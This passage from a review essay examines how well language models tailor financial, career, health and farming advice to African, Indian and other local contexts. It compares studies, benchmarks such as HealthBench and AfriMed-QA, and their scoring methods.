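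In all these experiments, the household has money to invest and a bank or broker to invest it through. No published experiments appear to compare advice across countries on mobile money, savings groups (whose members pool their savings and lend to each other) or informal credit. This is a serious gap, because a smallholder is more likely to ask where to keep the harvest money until planting than how to divide it between bonds and stocks. The answer might be a mobile money account, a savings group or fertiliser bought early, and none of these is among the 20 products.

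### Career advice for ten African countries

*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* comes closest to a cross-country test of everyday advice in Africa. Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025) asked six models what entry-level computing jobs require in Egypt, Tunisia, Morocco, Senegal, Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Zambia and South Africa. They compared the 60 replies with an international standard for computing degrees and scored how far each took account of local industry, languages, national policies and institutions.

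The models consistently recommended technical skills such as programming and cloud computing. They averaged 35.4 per cent for awareness of local context, and Mistral's model scored zero. Eze and colleagues conclude that the advice carried over Western assumptions, especially about infrastructure.

Such an assumption can matter when the advice is to learn cloud computing. To practise, a student needs steady electricity, an affordable internet connection and often a bank card that a foreign company will accept. An employer in Nairobi may well want the skill, and if so, recommending it is correct. But a student without these resources can't follow the advice unless it also explains how to learn with what the student has.

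The context score is a poor measure of the quality of the advice. A reply scores higher if it discusses Ghanaian policy, but Bäckman's results show that a model can discuss local conditions and still recommend the same thing everywhere. A reply that mentions nothing specific to Ghana could also be excellent advice for a programmer in Accra.

Each model also gave only one reply per country, so chance could explain part of the ranking, in which the open models Llama 3 (4.47 out of 5 overall) and DeepSeek (4.25) scored higher than ChatGPT-4 (3.90) and Claude 3.5 (3.46). A more convincing test would compare the models' advice with what employers in each country say they look for in a graduate.

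### When the advice should stay the same

Uniform advice is correct if the principle behind it applies everywhere. For example, a model should recommend diversification to investors in both Germany and Ghana.

Some evidence suggests that models are good at such principles. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice throughout their lives. Nearly all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They would hold diversified funds and gradually move out of stocks after 45. This is closer to standard economic theory than what most respondents actually did.

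Bäckman found that models follow ordinary retail advice instead of academic finance. This probably doesn't contradict the work of Choukhmane and colleagues, who also found that GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb and round numbers and departed from the theory's finer points. Retail advice and academic theory both favour a cash reserve and diversified funds. They differ more on how to adjust for a household's situation, which depends partly on the country's pensions and prices. The simulation used American wages, taxes and investment returns, so it can't show that the same advice would work as well in Kenya. Keeping a reserve is good advice in both countries, but where to keep it depends on the local banks and inflation.

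The opposite danger is a model that changes its advice for no good reason. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to rate investors' appetite for risk on a scale from −14 to 28. The 1,720 investor profiles had male and female names from ten countries. The correct score depended on the investor's finances and goals, not nationality.

The investor's country made very little difference to the models' ratings. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with average ratings from 10.9 for Chinese profiles to 12.0 for Indonesian ones. For the other seven models, the gap between the highest and lowest country was under 0.8 points. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o in particular gave Nigerians and Indonesians higher scores, but its average for Nigerians was slightly below its average for Americans. The models made much larger errors for every country, rating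 the most cautious group of investors 7 to 13 points too high.

The study also shows how hard it is to define the right answer. Its scoring rule ignores nationality but subtracts a point for an income under $50,000, and most people in Nigeria or India earn less than that. It adds a point for investors who use only US dollars, although a household that pays its bills in naira takes on exchange-rate risk by saving only in dollars. In the first version of the paper, Chawla and colleagues wrote that investors in populous, poorer countries tolerate more risk because they are used to unstable, informal economies. The published version describes a stereotype that these investors tolerate less risk. Judged against these two expectations, the same ratings would have looked biased in opposite directions.

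Advice that changes to fit the country can still be questionable. Fieberg and colleagues found signs of *home bias* in the models' advice, a tendency to favour investments from the investor's own country. Human investors do this too. Home bias makes a portfolio look local, but it also ties the investor's savings to the same economy as their job.

The clearest evidence of advice that varies by stereotype comes from India. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had GPT-4o advise thousands of invented Indians who all made the same request. The model also estimated each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. Some profiles named one of 777 districts. The estimates followed real differences between places fairly well, and states' average estimates correlated with their economic output per person at about 0.8 or more.

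The same ability to guess someone's circumstances produced large gaps between social groups. In the profiles that varied caste, men ended up with 49 per cent more than comparable women after following the advice. People from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official categories for historically disadvantaged groups, ended up with about 38 per cent less than people in the General category. Women more often got suggestions about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, while men more often got suggestions about investing and starting a business.

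These amounts are the model's guesses, and some of the gaps may reflect real inequality in India. But a woman with substantial savings would still get the beginner's advice if the model guessed from her sex that she had none.

The effect is smaller in ordinary investment advice. *The Worth of a "Wo"* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) changed only the word "man" to "woman" in requests to 33 models, which lowered the recommended share of equity funds by 1.8 percentage points. Choukhmane and colleagues found that gender labels like these explained about a third of the difference between the advice men and women got, and differences in what they wrote explained the rest. Explicit labels for race made essentially no difference.

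An assistant that learns that a user lives in a poor district of Bihar could use this to look up the deposit insurance limit, which is the same for everyone with an account at an insured Indian bank. It could also assume that the user is poor, which is likely but may be false. Making that assumption is riskier, and the assistant could avoid it by asking how much the user has saved.

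## Ratings of health answers by local clinicians

In two studies from 2026, experienced doctors in Kenya and Rwanda graded models' answers to questions from local health workers. In both countries, the doctors rated the models' answers higher than those of their own colleagues.

### Questions from Kenyan nurses and Rwandan health workers

In Kenya, 145 nurses from three counties wrote 7,606 short cases based on the patients they see. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had 51 Kenyan doctors answer the cases by hand, as if advising the nurse. The team removed unsuitable cases and 231 poor or incomplete answers, which if anything made the doctors look better. It then drew 507 of the remaining 5,107 cases at random across 12 areas of care.

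Five models answered the same vignettes in mid-2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and MedGemma. Six Kenyan family physicians with at least ten years' experience scored the answers in 11 domains without knowing their source. The scale ran from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), so a high score for harm means a low risk of harm.

| Domain | Kenyan doctors | Best-rated model |
|---|---|---|
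| Leaving out critical information | 2.58 | 4.68 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.73 |
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.73 |
| Understanding the question | 2.99 | 4.74 |
| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.68 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.80 |
| Fit to local culture, region and resources | 4.33 | 4.86 |
| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.94 |
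| Avoiding irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.35 |

The models clearly beat the doctors in nine domains and roughly tied with them in the other two. Fit to local context was one of the doctors' best results, but o3 still scored about half a point higher.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) used questions from community health workers, who have narrower training than nurses. In four Rwandan districts, 101 of these workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and local nurses accepted 5,609 of the recordings. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five models wrote answers. For 524 of the questions, six senior Rwandan doctors rated the answers in 11 domains. The team dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not resolve their disagreements.

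On questions in English, Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron, an open medical model, 3.99. All five scored significantly higher than the clinicians. Gemini beat the general practitioners by 0.38 to 1.10 points in every domain, including local context. On questions in Kinyarwanda, Meditron produced no usable answers. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than they had in English, but still higher than the clinicians.

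Gemini scored lowest on water, sanitation and hygiene (4.32), the topic on which the general practitioners scored highest (3.99). Advice on clean water may depend more on what is available in a village than advice on depression does. But the study spread about 500 questions over 18 topics, so these results could be due to chance.

### How the raters scored fit to context

Rutunda and colleagues adapted their rubric from one that Google had used for a medical model, and added local context after consulting people in Rwanda. Raters judged whether an answer considered regional, cultural and resource-specific factors. The Kenyan rubric defined local context in nearly the same way.

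An answer could fall short in several ways. Mwaniki and colleagues give the example of a correct treatment with a drug that a rural clinic doesn't have. An answer might also call for a laboratory test that the clinic can't run, refer the patient to a service that doesn't exist, or apply a foreign guideline, as models did with brain scans in France. Each rater gave a single score covering all these problems, so readers can't tell from the average whether a 3 reflects an unavailable drug or, for example, a tactless remark about contraception.

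Low scores were rare. To average 4.86, o3 must have received full marks for context on at least 85 per cent of its answers. The model was trained largely on foreign text, yet it scored higher than Kenyan doctors at fitting advice to Kenya. One likely reason is that raters can credit only what an answer states. A doctor who picks a drug because every dispensary stocks it has no reason to mention that to a Kenyan nurse, whereas a model may name the national guideline and add what to do if the drug has run out.

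Under this rubric, doctors could even lose marks for good local judgement. Suppose a nurse at a dispensary without a laboratory describes a newborn with a fever. A doctor who knows such places might tell the nurse to give a first dose of antibiotics, keep the baby warm and send it to hospital at once. A model might give the same advice but add a blood count, a blood culture and a chest X-ray "where available". The rater could then mark the doctor down for leaving out the tests, and give the model full marks for context because its answer included the words "where available". Mwaniki and colleagues warn that the doctors may have scored low partly because they sensibly allowed for costs and missing drugs.

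### An easier test than a clinic

The Kenyan prompt gave the models a lot of help by telling each one to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, suit its advice to a community nurse there and use local guidelines where appropriate. Raters scored answers on exactly those things in two of the 11 domains, but the doctors did not know what the domains were. Mwaniki and colleagues say they never meant the two tasks to be equivalent, since they wanted to see the best that models could do.

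Every prompt mentioned Kenya, so the models could hardly default to advice meant for another country. A nurse who types the same case into a general chatbot without mentioning Kenya might get quite different advice, as happened with the headache patient when Wong changed only the language or the city.

The questions were also more complete than many real ones. Rwandan nurses rejected 21 per cent of the recordings because they lacked information a clinician would need, ignored the set format or were inaudible. Health workers will send such questions in practice, and a good assistant would have to ask for the missing facts, but neither study allowed follow-up. The case format covered the patient's symptoms and history and what the health worker thought and did, but had no section for the drugs in stock at the clinic, so a rater usually couldn't tell whether the advice was feasible there.

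Senior local doctors are probably the best judges either team could have found, but they may have learned from the same textbooks as the models. If a national guideline recommends a test that few district hospitals can do, a rater scoring agreement with guidelines will reward an answer that repeats it. The Kenyan raters also agreed only weakly with each other, with kappa scores from −0.10 to 0.40 on the models' answers and from 0.07 to 0.55 on the doctors'. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, so these scores make the agreement look worse than it is. Still, small differences between models don't mean much.

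Outperforming the local doctors was also easier than it might seem. More than half of the 51 doctors had been working for less than a year. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on each case and wrote a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek to 1,015 for Gemini. Longer answers can include more of what a rater is looking for, and the Rwandan raters also seemed to favour them, though a busy nurse may not want to read a thousand words about one patient.

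Still, a Kenyan nurse would normally ask a junior doctor, and often has nobody to ask at all. The answers from o3 cost less than two US cents each. Both studies are strong evidence that models trained on rich-country text can give sound advice for an African clinic, at least in English and when the prompt names the country. Finding out whether patients do better requires studies of care itself, such as the one with the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, in which an AI assistant reduced clinicians' errors, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

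### African exam questions

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries, and it does not use local doctors' answers as the comparison. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, over 1,200 need a short written answer, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. The team told clinicians to use only African sources, not preparation material for American exams.

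GPT-4o scored highest of the 30 models, with 79 per cent on the experts' multiple-choice questions, about 9 points below its score on questions in the style of the American licensing exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 6 points lower on the experts' questions than on the American-style ones. Scores have risen since, and the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists results of up to 85.7 per cent on the multiple-choice part.

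The gap may have causes other than ignorance of Africa. The African questions may be harder, and the American ones have been online for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Models did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on those that didn't, probably because trainees wrote most of the questions that named a place and professors wrote the harder questions. Many of the questions would also have the same answer anywhere. In one example, a woman with HIV has muscle weakness and raised muscle enzymes, and the correct diagnosis is polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles.

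Olatunji and colleagues point to real differences between places. Cancer patients in Africa typically see a doctor much later than patients in Western countries, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit. A description of a rash has to give the colour it appears on dark skin. But a total score doesn't show how often models get these details wrong.

The team also had 58 clinicians and 321 other people rate answers without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them. For patients' questions, both groups preferred the models' answers, and the clinicians' short answers were rated worst for leaving out relevant information. The non-clinicians judged whether an answer reflected the local African context, but the team did not ask them whether it was correct. The team asked the clinicians whether local African expertise was required, not whether the answer showed any.

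### HealthBench and its checklists

OpenAI's HealthBench replaces a rater's overall impression with a checklist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 49 languages and 26 specialties. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader model checks one criterion at a time, and the score for the answer is

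$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose the criteria for a patient with chest pain award 9 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for warning against driving and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and deduct 8 for suggesting that the patient wait until morning. An answer that recommends an ambulance and warns against driving, but adds that mild pain can wait until morning, scores 9 + 6 − 8 = 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent.

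Two of HealthBench's seven themes are directly relevant to locally wrong advice. The *global health* theme tests whether an answer suits the resources and common diseases of the patient's setting. The *context seeking* theme tests whether a model asks for important facts that are missing. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) described models as still unreliable at context seeking.

The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). People on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans got Luna, and people on the more expensive plans got Sol. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, Consensus uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated, and Professional covers questions from clinicians.

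| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI gives no separate scores for the themes in the health sections of these documents, so a model could improve overall without getting better at global health or at asking where the patient is.

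The figures are corrected for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate. The Kenyan ratings had no such correction. Gemini's median answer there was 1,015 words, probably about 6,500 characters, and would have lost about 27 points out of 100. The doctors' 100 words would have gained about 8. OpenAI worked out the correction for its own test, so these estimates only roughly indicate how much length can matter.

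Checklists also produce much lower scores than overall ratings. Rwandan doctors gave GPT-4o and o3-mini about 4.5 out of 5, but OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of only 32.0 and 37.8 per cent for them. The questions were different, but an answer can seem excellent to a reader and still lack most of what a panel of doctors wanted. Human answers also score low on checklists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0. So the Kenyan doctors' low marks may reflect how people write answers as much as medicine in Kenya.

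OpenAI believes the main test is nearing a "noise ceiling", beyond which better models can hardly score higher, and recommends the Professional version instead. Some of that noise comes from criteria that are wrong for the patient's country.

### Criteria written for another country

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) evaluates Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 HealthBench questions and scored consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly. Some of the scoring criteria assumed an American setting. Asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot correctly replied that India does not forbid it, but the criterion required a mention of American law. On fish in pregnancy, it recommended rohu and katla, which are common in India,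 while the criteria called for a list based on the American market. On the cost of a contraceptive coil, it gave prices in rupees and noted that government hospitals fit them free, but the criteria called for prices in dollars and information about American insurance.

These criteria contain the same wrong default that the audits found in models. A model trained to score well on them would learn to add American facts to its answers for users in Mumbai.

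Another complaint in *Beyond the Rubric* is less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she cried every day and could not sleep, and asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that such drugs need a prescription in India, but they also need one in the United States. A chatbot may be wise not to name them, but that has little to do with India. The two reviewers were also co-authors and worked with the charity that built the chatbot, so they were not independent judges of it.

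Kenyan critics objected that HealthBench's criteria rely on expert opinion over stronger evidence, neglect tropical diseases and assume Western practice, according to a summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). They proposed criteria based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but did not run a test. The objection about expert opinion seems weaker for the Professional version of HealthBench. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) found that guidelines supported about 89 per cent of that version's clinical criteria and contradicted only 28 of 985. However, a guideline supports a criterion only for places where doctors follow that guideline, and good guidelines can differ substantially, as the stroke protocols in France and the United States do.

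*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores of health answers depend on the country the grading criteria are written for. The team adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japan, had Japanese doctors check every change, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. In a case about a patient with chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number, and not driving. Its answer scored 0.51 out of 1 on the translated criteria, which still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the adapted ones. Of 54 answers to this case from 18 models, none met the translated criterion on calling for help and 48 met the Japanese one.

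Average scores showed almost none of this. Adapting the test raised the mean by only 0.027 and barely changed the ranking of models, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would see no problem with the translation. But when the grader marked identical answers, its verdict changed on 17.7 per cent of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3 per cent of the unchanged criteria.

Japanese criteria raised the scores of the best models and lowered those of some weak ones. On the criteria specific to Japan, such as those on local drugs and guidelines, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.13 to 0.15 and reached between 0.57 and 0.68. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell by 0.05 to 0.21. The foreign criteria had therefore understated the difference between models that know Japanese medicine and models that don't. Of HealthBench's five kinds of criteria, awareness of the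 patient's context had the lowest average across all 18 models, at 0.38.

The adaptation also tested a model's local knowledge. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with web search and had to cite Japanese sources. Specialists rewrote only 4.4 per cent of the criteria from scratch, and later reviewers found foreign assumptions in just five of 1,020. That is a good result, but the model was explicitly told to adapt the criteria to one rich, well-documented country. The five looked Japanese at first glance. One named a Japanese institution, but the service patients were supposed to get from it did not exist in Japan.

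## Ratings of farming answers by local agronomists

Agronomists in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar have also rated models' answers very highly. But when a nonprofit compared models' answers with those of experts in Bihar one fact at a time, models without special training left out 58 to 87 per cent of the experts' facts. An answer can be correct and useful without including everything an expert would say, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

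### High marks in Kenya and Bihar

The ratings come from the AIEP initiative, funded by the Gates Foundation, in which five teams built AI advisory services for smallholders in Kenya and Bihar. The teams struggled to choose between models because the usual rankings cover subjects such as programming and mathematics but not farming. Collis and colleagues therefore worked with agronomists in both countries on a test of 114 questions in English. The agronomists chose some of the questions, and others came from the 28,896 that people had asked the services. The agronomists also wrote reference answers.

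The team put the questions to several models, and agronomists rated the answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. They rated all the models very highly, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with only 114 questions and most marks near the top of the scale, the test could easily miss a modest difference.

Collis and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to rate answers. A judge model's ratings were similar to the agronomists' overall, though sometimes slightly lower, but the correlation on individual answers was only low to medium. A judge model can therefore confirm that answers are generally good, but it is less useful for picking the better of two good models. Measures that count the words an answer shares with the reference answer did worse, since good advice can be phrased in many ways.

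Writing questions with a single right answer was also hard. The right amount of fertiliser, for example, depends on what grew on the plot before, how much the farmer has already applied, which products the farmer can find and afford, and which government schemes help pay for them.

A question writer can include all the local facts an answer depends on, or choose questions that don't depend on them. Either choice removes much of what makes advice locally wrong. If the writer does neither, a sensible general answer may deserve full marks, because anything more specific would be a guess. The high ratings are therefore good evidence that models know ordinary agronomy and explain it well, but weaker evidence that a particular farmer could act on the advice. A survey of users of the AIEP services found complaints about completeness and relevance.

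*KrishokChat* (2026), a test in Bengali, draws on real questions from farmers. Interviewers collected 300 by asking smallholders in two districts of Bangladesh what they would otherwise have asked an extension officer, and another 700 came from Facebook groups and a website for farmers. The questions were typically short and colloquial, and left out a lot of detail.

### Counting the facts in an expert's answer

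The study from Bihar is the work of Digital Green, a nonprofit that also ran one of the five AIEP services, FarmerChat. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, scored models as follows:

1. They grouped similar questions from FarmerChat's users and gave priority to the common ones. About a fifth of the question types made up 70 per cent of the volume.
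2. Four local experts corrected models' draft answers to 11,966 of these questions. They fixed errors and added details such as locally approved pesticides and planting dates for Bihar. The corrected drafts became the golden answers.
3. A language model split the golden answers into 110,723 single facts, or about nine per answer.
4. To test a model, they split its answer in the same way and had a language model match the two lists by meaning.

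The two main scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expert facts that the model's answer contains}}{\text{all facts in the expert answer}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{facts in the model's answer that match an expert fact}}{\text{all facts in the model's answer}}$$

A separate check looks for contradictions, such as a different dose or a "do" where the experts wrote "don't".

Singh and colleagues use advice on urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to show how they split an answer into facts. The expert advises a rice farmer to apply 120 kg per hectare in two doses, at 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. This advice contains five facts: the total amount, the number of doses, the timing of the first dose, the timing of the second, and the need for moist soil.

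Suppose a model tells the farmer to split the urea into two doses, apply the first three weeks after transplanting, and weed the field beforehand. Two of these three facts match, so recall is 2/5, or 40 per cent, and precision is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Their harmonic mean, known as F1, is 50 per cent.

Nothing in that answer is false. The advice to weed first is sensible, because weeds would take up some of the fertiliser, but it lowers the answer's precision because the expert didn't mention it. The serious omission is the amount of urea, so the farmer doesn't know how much to buy.

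If the model also wrongly tells the farmer to apply 300 kg per hectare, recall stays at 40 per cent and precision falls only to 50 per cent, but the advice is much worse. A farmer who doesn't know the amount can ask a neighbour, while one who believes the wrong figure may waste money and damage the crop. Only the contradiction check distinguishes an omitted dose from a wrong one.

The scores also depend on how finely the language model splits the answers into facts. In another example from Singh and colleagues, a single fact combines an amount with a date (60 kg per hectare at 21 days). If the expert's advice consisted of two such facts plus the moist soil, the model's first answer would probably match none of them, because it gives no amount. Recall for the same answer would then drop from 40 per cent to zero.

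### Short answers and missing facts

The table shows some results on 1,197 questions that Singh and colleagues kept out of training. "Tuned" models had extra training on facts from Bihar.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 18.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, tuned on expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% |
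| GPT-4o Mini, tuned on a larger mixed set | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on a larger mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% |

Much of the low recall comes from short answers. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how many facts a model gave compared with the experts. For untuned GPT-4o Mini the result is 0.41, which means fewer than four facts against the experts' nine. Even if all of them had matched the experts' facts, recall could not have been much above 41 per cent. Llama 3 8B gave little more than one fact per answer, and the experts had nearly always given it too.

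Only about half of what Kimi K2 wrote was relevant to the question, and the same was true of Qwen 3 235B. Singh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt may not have suited these models, so their scores may be a poor measure of what they know about farming.

Recall also gives every fact the same weight. An answer loses as much for omitting the moist soil, which matters in any country, as for omitting the name of a pesticide approved in India. The study therefore can't show how much of the shortfall comes from missing local knowledge. Researchers could find out by labelling each expert fact as local or general and comparing recall on the two kinds.

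*Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) used similar fact matching on 100 questions set in American states. GPT-4o's recall was 55.8 per cent, about twice its figure for Bihar. But experts produced the reference answers by editing the better answers of another model, DeepSeek R1. Such answers may be easier for other models to match, whatever the country.

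Contradictions were rare in Bihar, where the untuned baseline had a contradiction rate of 3.2 per cent on 200 questions about pesticides, or about six cases. This fits the high marks for correctness in the AIEP ratings, since an answer can omit most of an expert's points without contradicting any of them.

The AIEP agronomists also gave high marks for comprehensiveness, which is harder to reconcile with a recall of 26 per cent. They may have judged whether an answer covered what the question called for, which is easier than including everything on another expert's list. The two projects also used different questions and may have elicited answers of different lengths. Similarly, doctors rate health answers highly overall, but the answers score much lower on HealthBench's checklists.

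### Training on local experts' answers

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the models. They trained GPT-4o Mini on questions paired with the experts' facts, which nearly doubled its recall, from 26.2 to 50.3 per cent, but lowered its precision from 64.3 to 53.3 per cent. They consider this worthwhile because leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding a marginally imprecise recommendation. That is reasonable if the additions are harmless, but the precision score doesn't distinguish harmless additions from false ones.

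Some of the gain may come from longer answers, or from learning which points these particular experts like to include, so the model may not have learned twice as much about Bihar. Dividing recall by precision suggests that the tuned model gave almost as many facts as the experts, and more than twice as many as before training. This estimate is rough, since Singh and colleagues put the rise for tuned models at about 40 per cent. They also suggest that training partly brought out knowledge the model already had. A useful control would be an untuned model told to give nine specific facts.

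Four agronomists compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and chose the tuned model's answer in 203 of 308 cases, or 66 per cent. They had to pick one even if they saw no difference, and only one agronomist judged each question. They may also have favoured longer answers, as the Rwandan doctors seemed to. Still, they chose the untuned model's answer in a third of the comparisons, though its recall was about half the tuned model's, so the difference in recall probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

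The effect on safety is uncertain. The contradiction rate on pesticide questions was 1.4 per cent for the improved system and 3.2 per cent for the baseline. That is about three cases against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improved system also included a second model that rewrote the facts in a friendlier style and added safety advice, so training may not account for all of the difference.

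Even a few contradictions can matter with pesticides. In one of the paper's examples, the experts recommend 0.5 millilitres of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water and the model recommends 5 millilitres, which could poison the crop. The check only catches conflicts with what the experts wrote, so if a model recommended a banned product that the expert answer didn't mention, the product might count only as an unmatched fact.

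More training data did not always help. Singh and colleagues made larger training sets by adding facts from extension documents, videos, web searches and other models' answers:

| Training examples for GPT-4o Mini | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| About 12,000, all from local experts | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| 42,000, mixed sources | 39.3% | 54.0% |
| 62,000, mixed sources | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| 130,000, mixed sources | 43.8% | 66.2% |

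With 62,000 mixed examples, recall was lower than with no extra training. Singh and colleagues suspect that the medium-sized sets contained enough machine-made material to draw the model away from the experts' answers, but not enough to make up for its lower quality. They may be right, but the pattern is odd enough that chance differences between training runs could have contributed. The larger GPT-4o had higher recall with the 130,000 mixed examples (58.7 per cent) than with the experts' examples alone (51.1 per cent), so a smaller set written by local experts isn't always better than a larger mixed one.

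Whether training seemed to work also depended on the reference used to check the answers. After training, GPT-4o Mini's F1 against the experts' facts rose from 37.2 to 51.8 per cent, but its score on FActScore, a method that checks claims against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Wikipedia has few details about pesticides and planting dates in Bihar, so it may have failed to support correct local claims. Alternatively, the tuned model may have made more false claims, and the two scores alone don't rule that out.

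The tuned model did best on irrigation, with an average F1 of 61 per cent, and worst on when to harvest, with 45 per cent. For vegetables, the score on harvest timing was only 23 per cent. Singh and colleagues point out that the right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which a fixed list of facts can hardly cover. These averages come from just 211 questions spread over 19 combinations of crop and topic, but they are consistent with the AIEP team's experience. The reviewers' behaviour is also consistent with it, since they agreed with each other over 90 per cent of the time on doses and rates, and less often on advice that depends on local conditions.

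Most of the untuned models date from 2024, and newer ones may well include more of the facts. But the results for GPT-4o Mini are still relevant, because a service for poor farmers may keep using a cheap model long after better ones are available. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that FarmerChat had more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, and that the organisation was tuning small models like GPT-4o Mini to keep the service affordable.

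The facts from Bihar can't all be reused in the other countries. Singh and colleagues found that basic principles, such as the ratio between nutrients, carry over, but advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and pesticide rules differ.

### Farming benchmarks

Newer models do extremely well on AI AgriBench, a farming test that leaves such differences out. The test comes from a consortium led by the University of Illinois, whose members include Bayer, John Deere, Microsoft and Digital Green. Its 416 questions come from the publications of American university extension services, and farming experts picked them as the best of 951 candidates. Three judge models compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it for accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness.

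Several systems scored above 95 per cent for accuracy, and more than half scored above 90. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Results were similar on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, which many of the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Letting a strong model retrieve farming documents didn't significantly improve its accuracy, presumably because its accuracy was already high.

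That is strong evidence that leading models understand agronomy, at least as American universities teach it. But the model that drafted the questions was told not to mention particular regions. The benchmark also leaves out the choice of seed and products, and any decision that depends on data about the farm. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026) describes the first version as a test of core knowledge, with harder questions to follow. A score of 95 per cent is therefore little evidence that a model would recommend a fertiliser that a dealer in Busia stocks.

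The American questions that Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues used name a place. One is about how to deal with knotweed in a barley field in Colorado in September. An answer passed if its F1 score was at least 80 per cent, the level at which experts consistently found answers satisfactory. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 13 existing models tested, passed on 36 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o on 5 per cent.

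These two American benchmarks disagree in much the same way as the AIEP ratings and the Digital Green study. Overall marks for answers to general questions are very high, while counts of facts in answers to specific questions are low. AI AgriBench covers newer models, which explains some of the difference. But the gap appears here without any poor country involved, so the low recall in Bihar isn't by itself evidence that models neglect Indian farmers.

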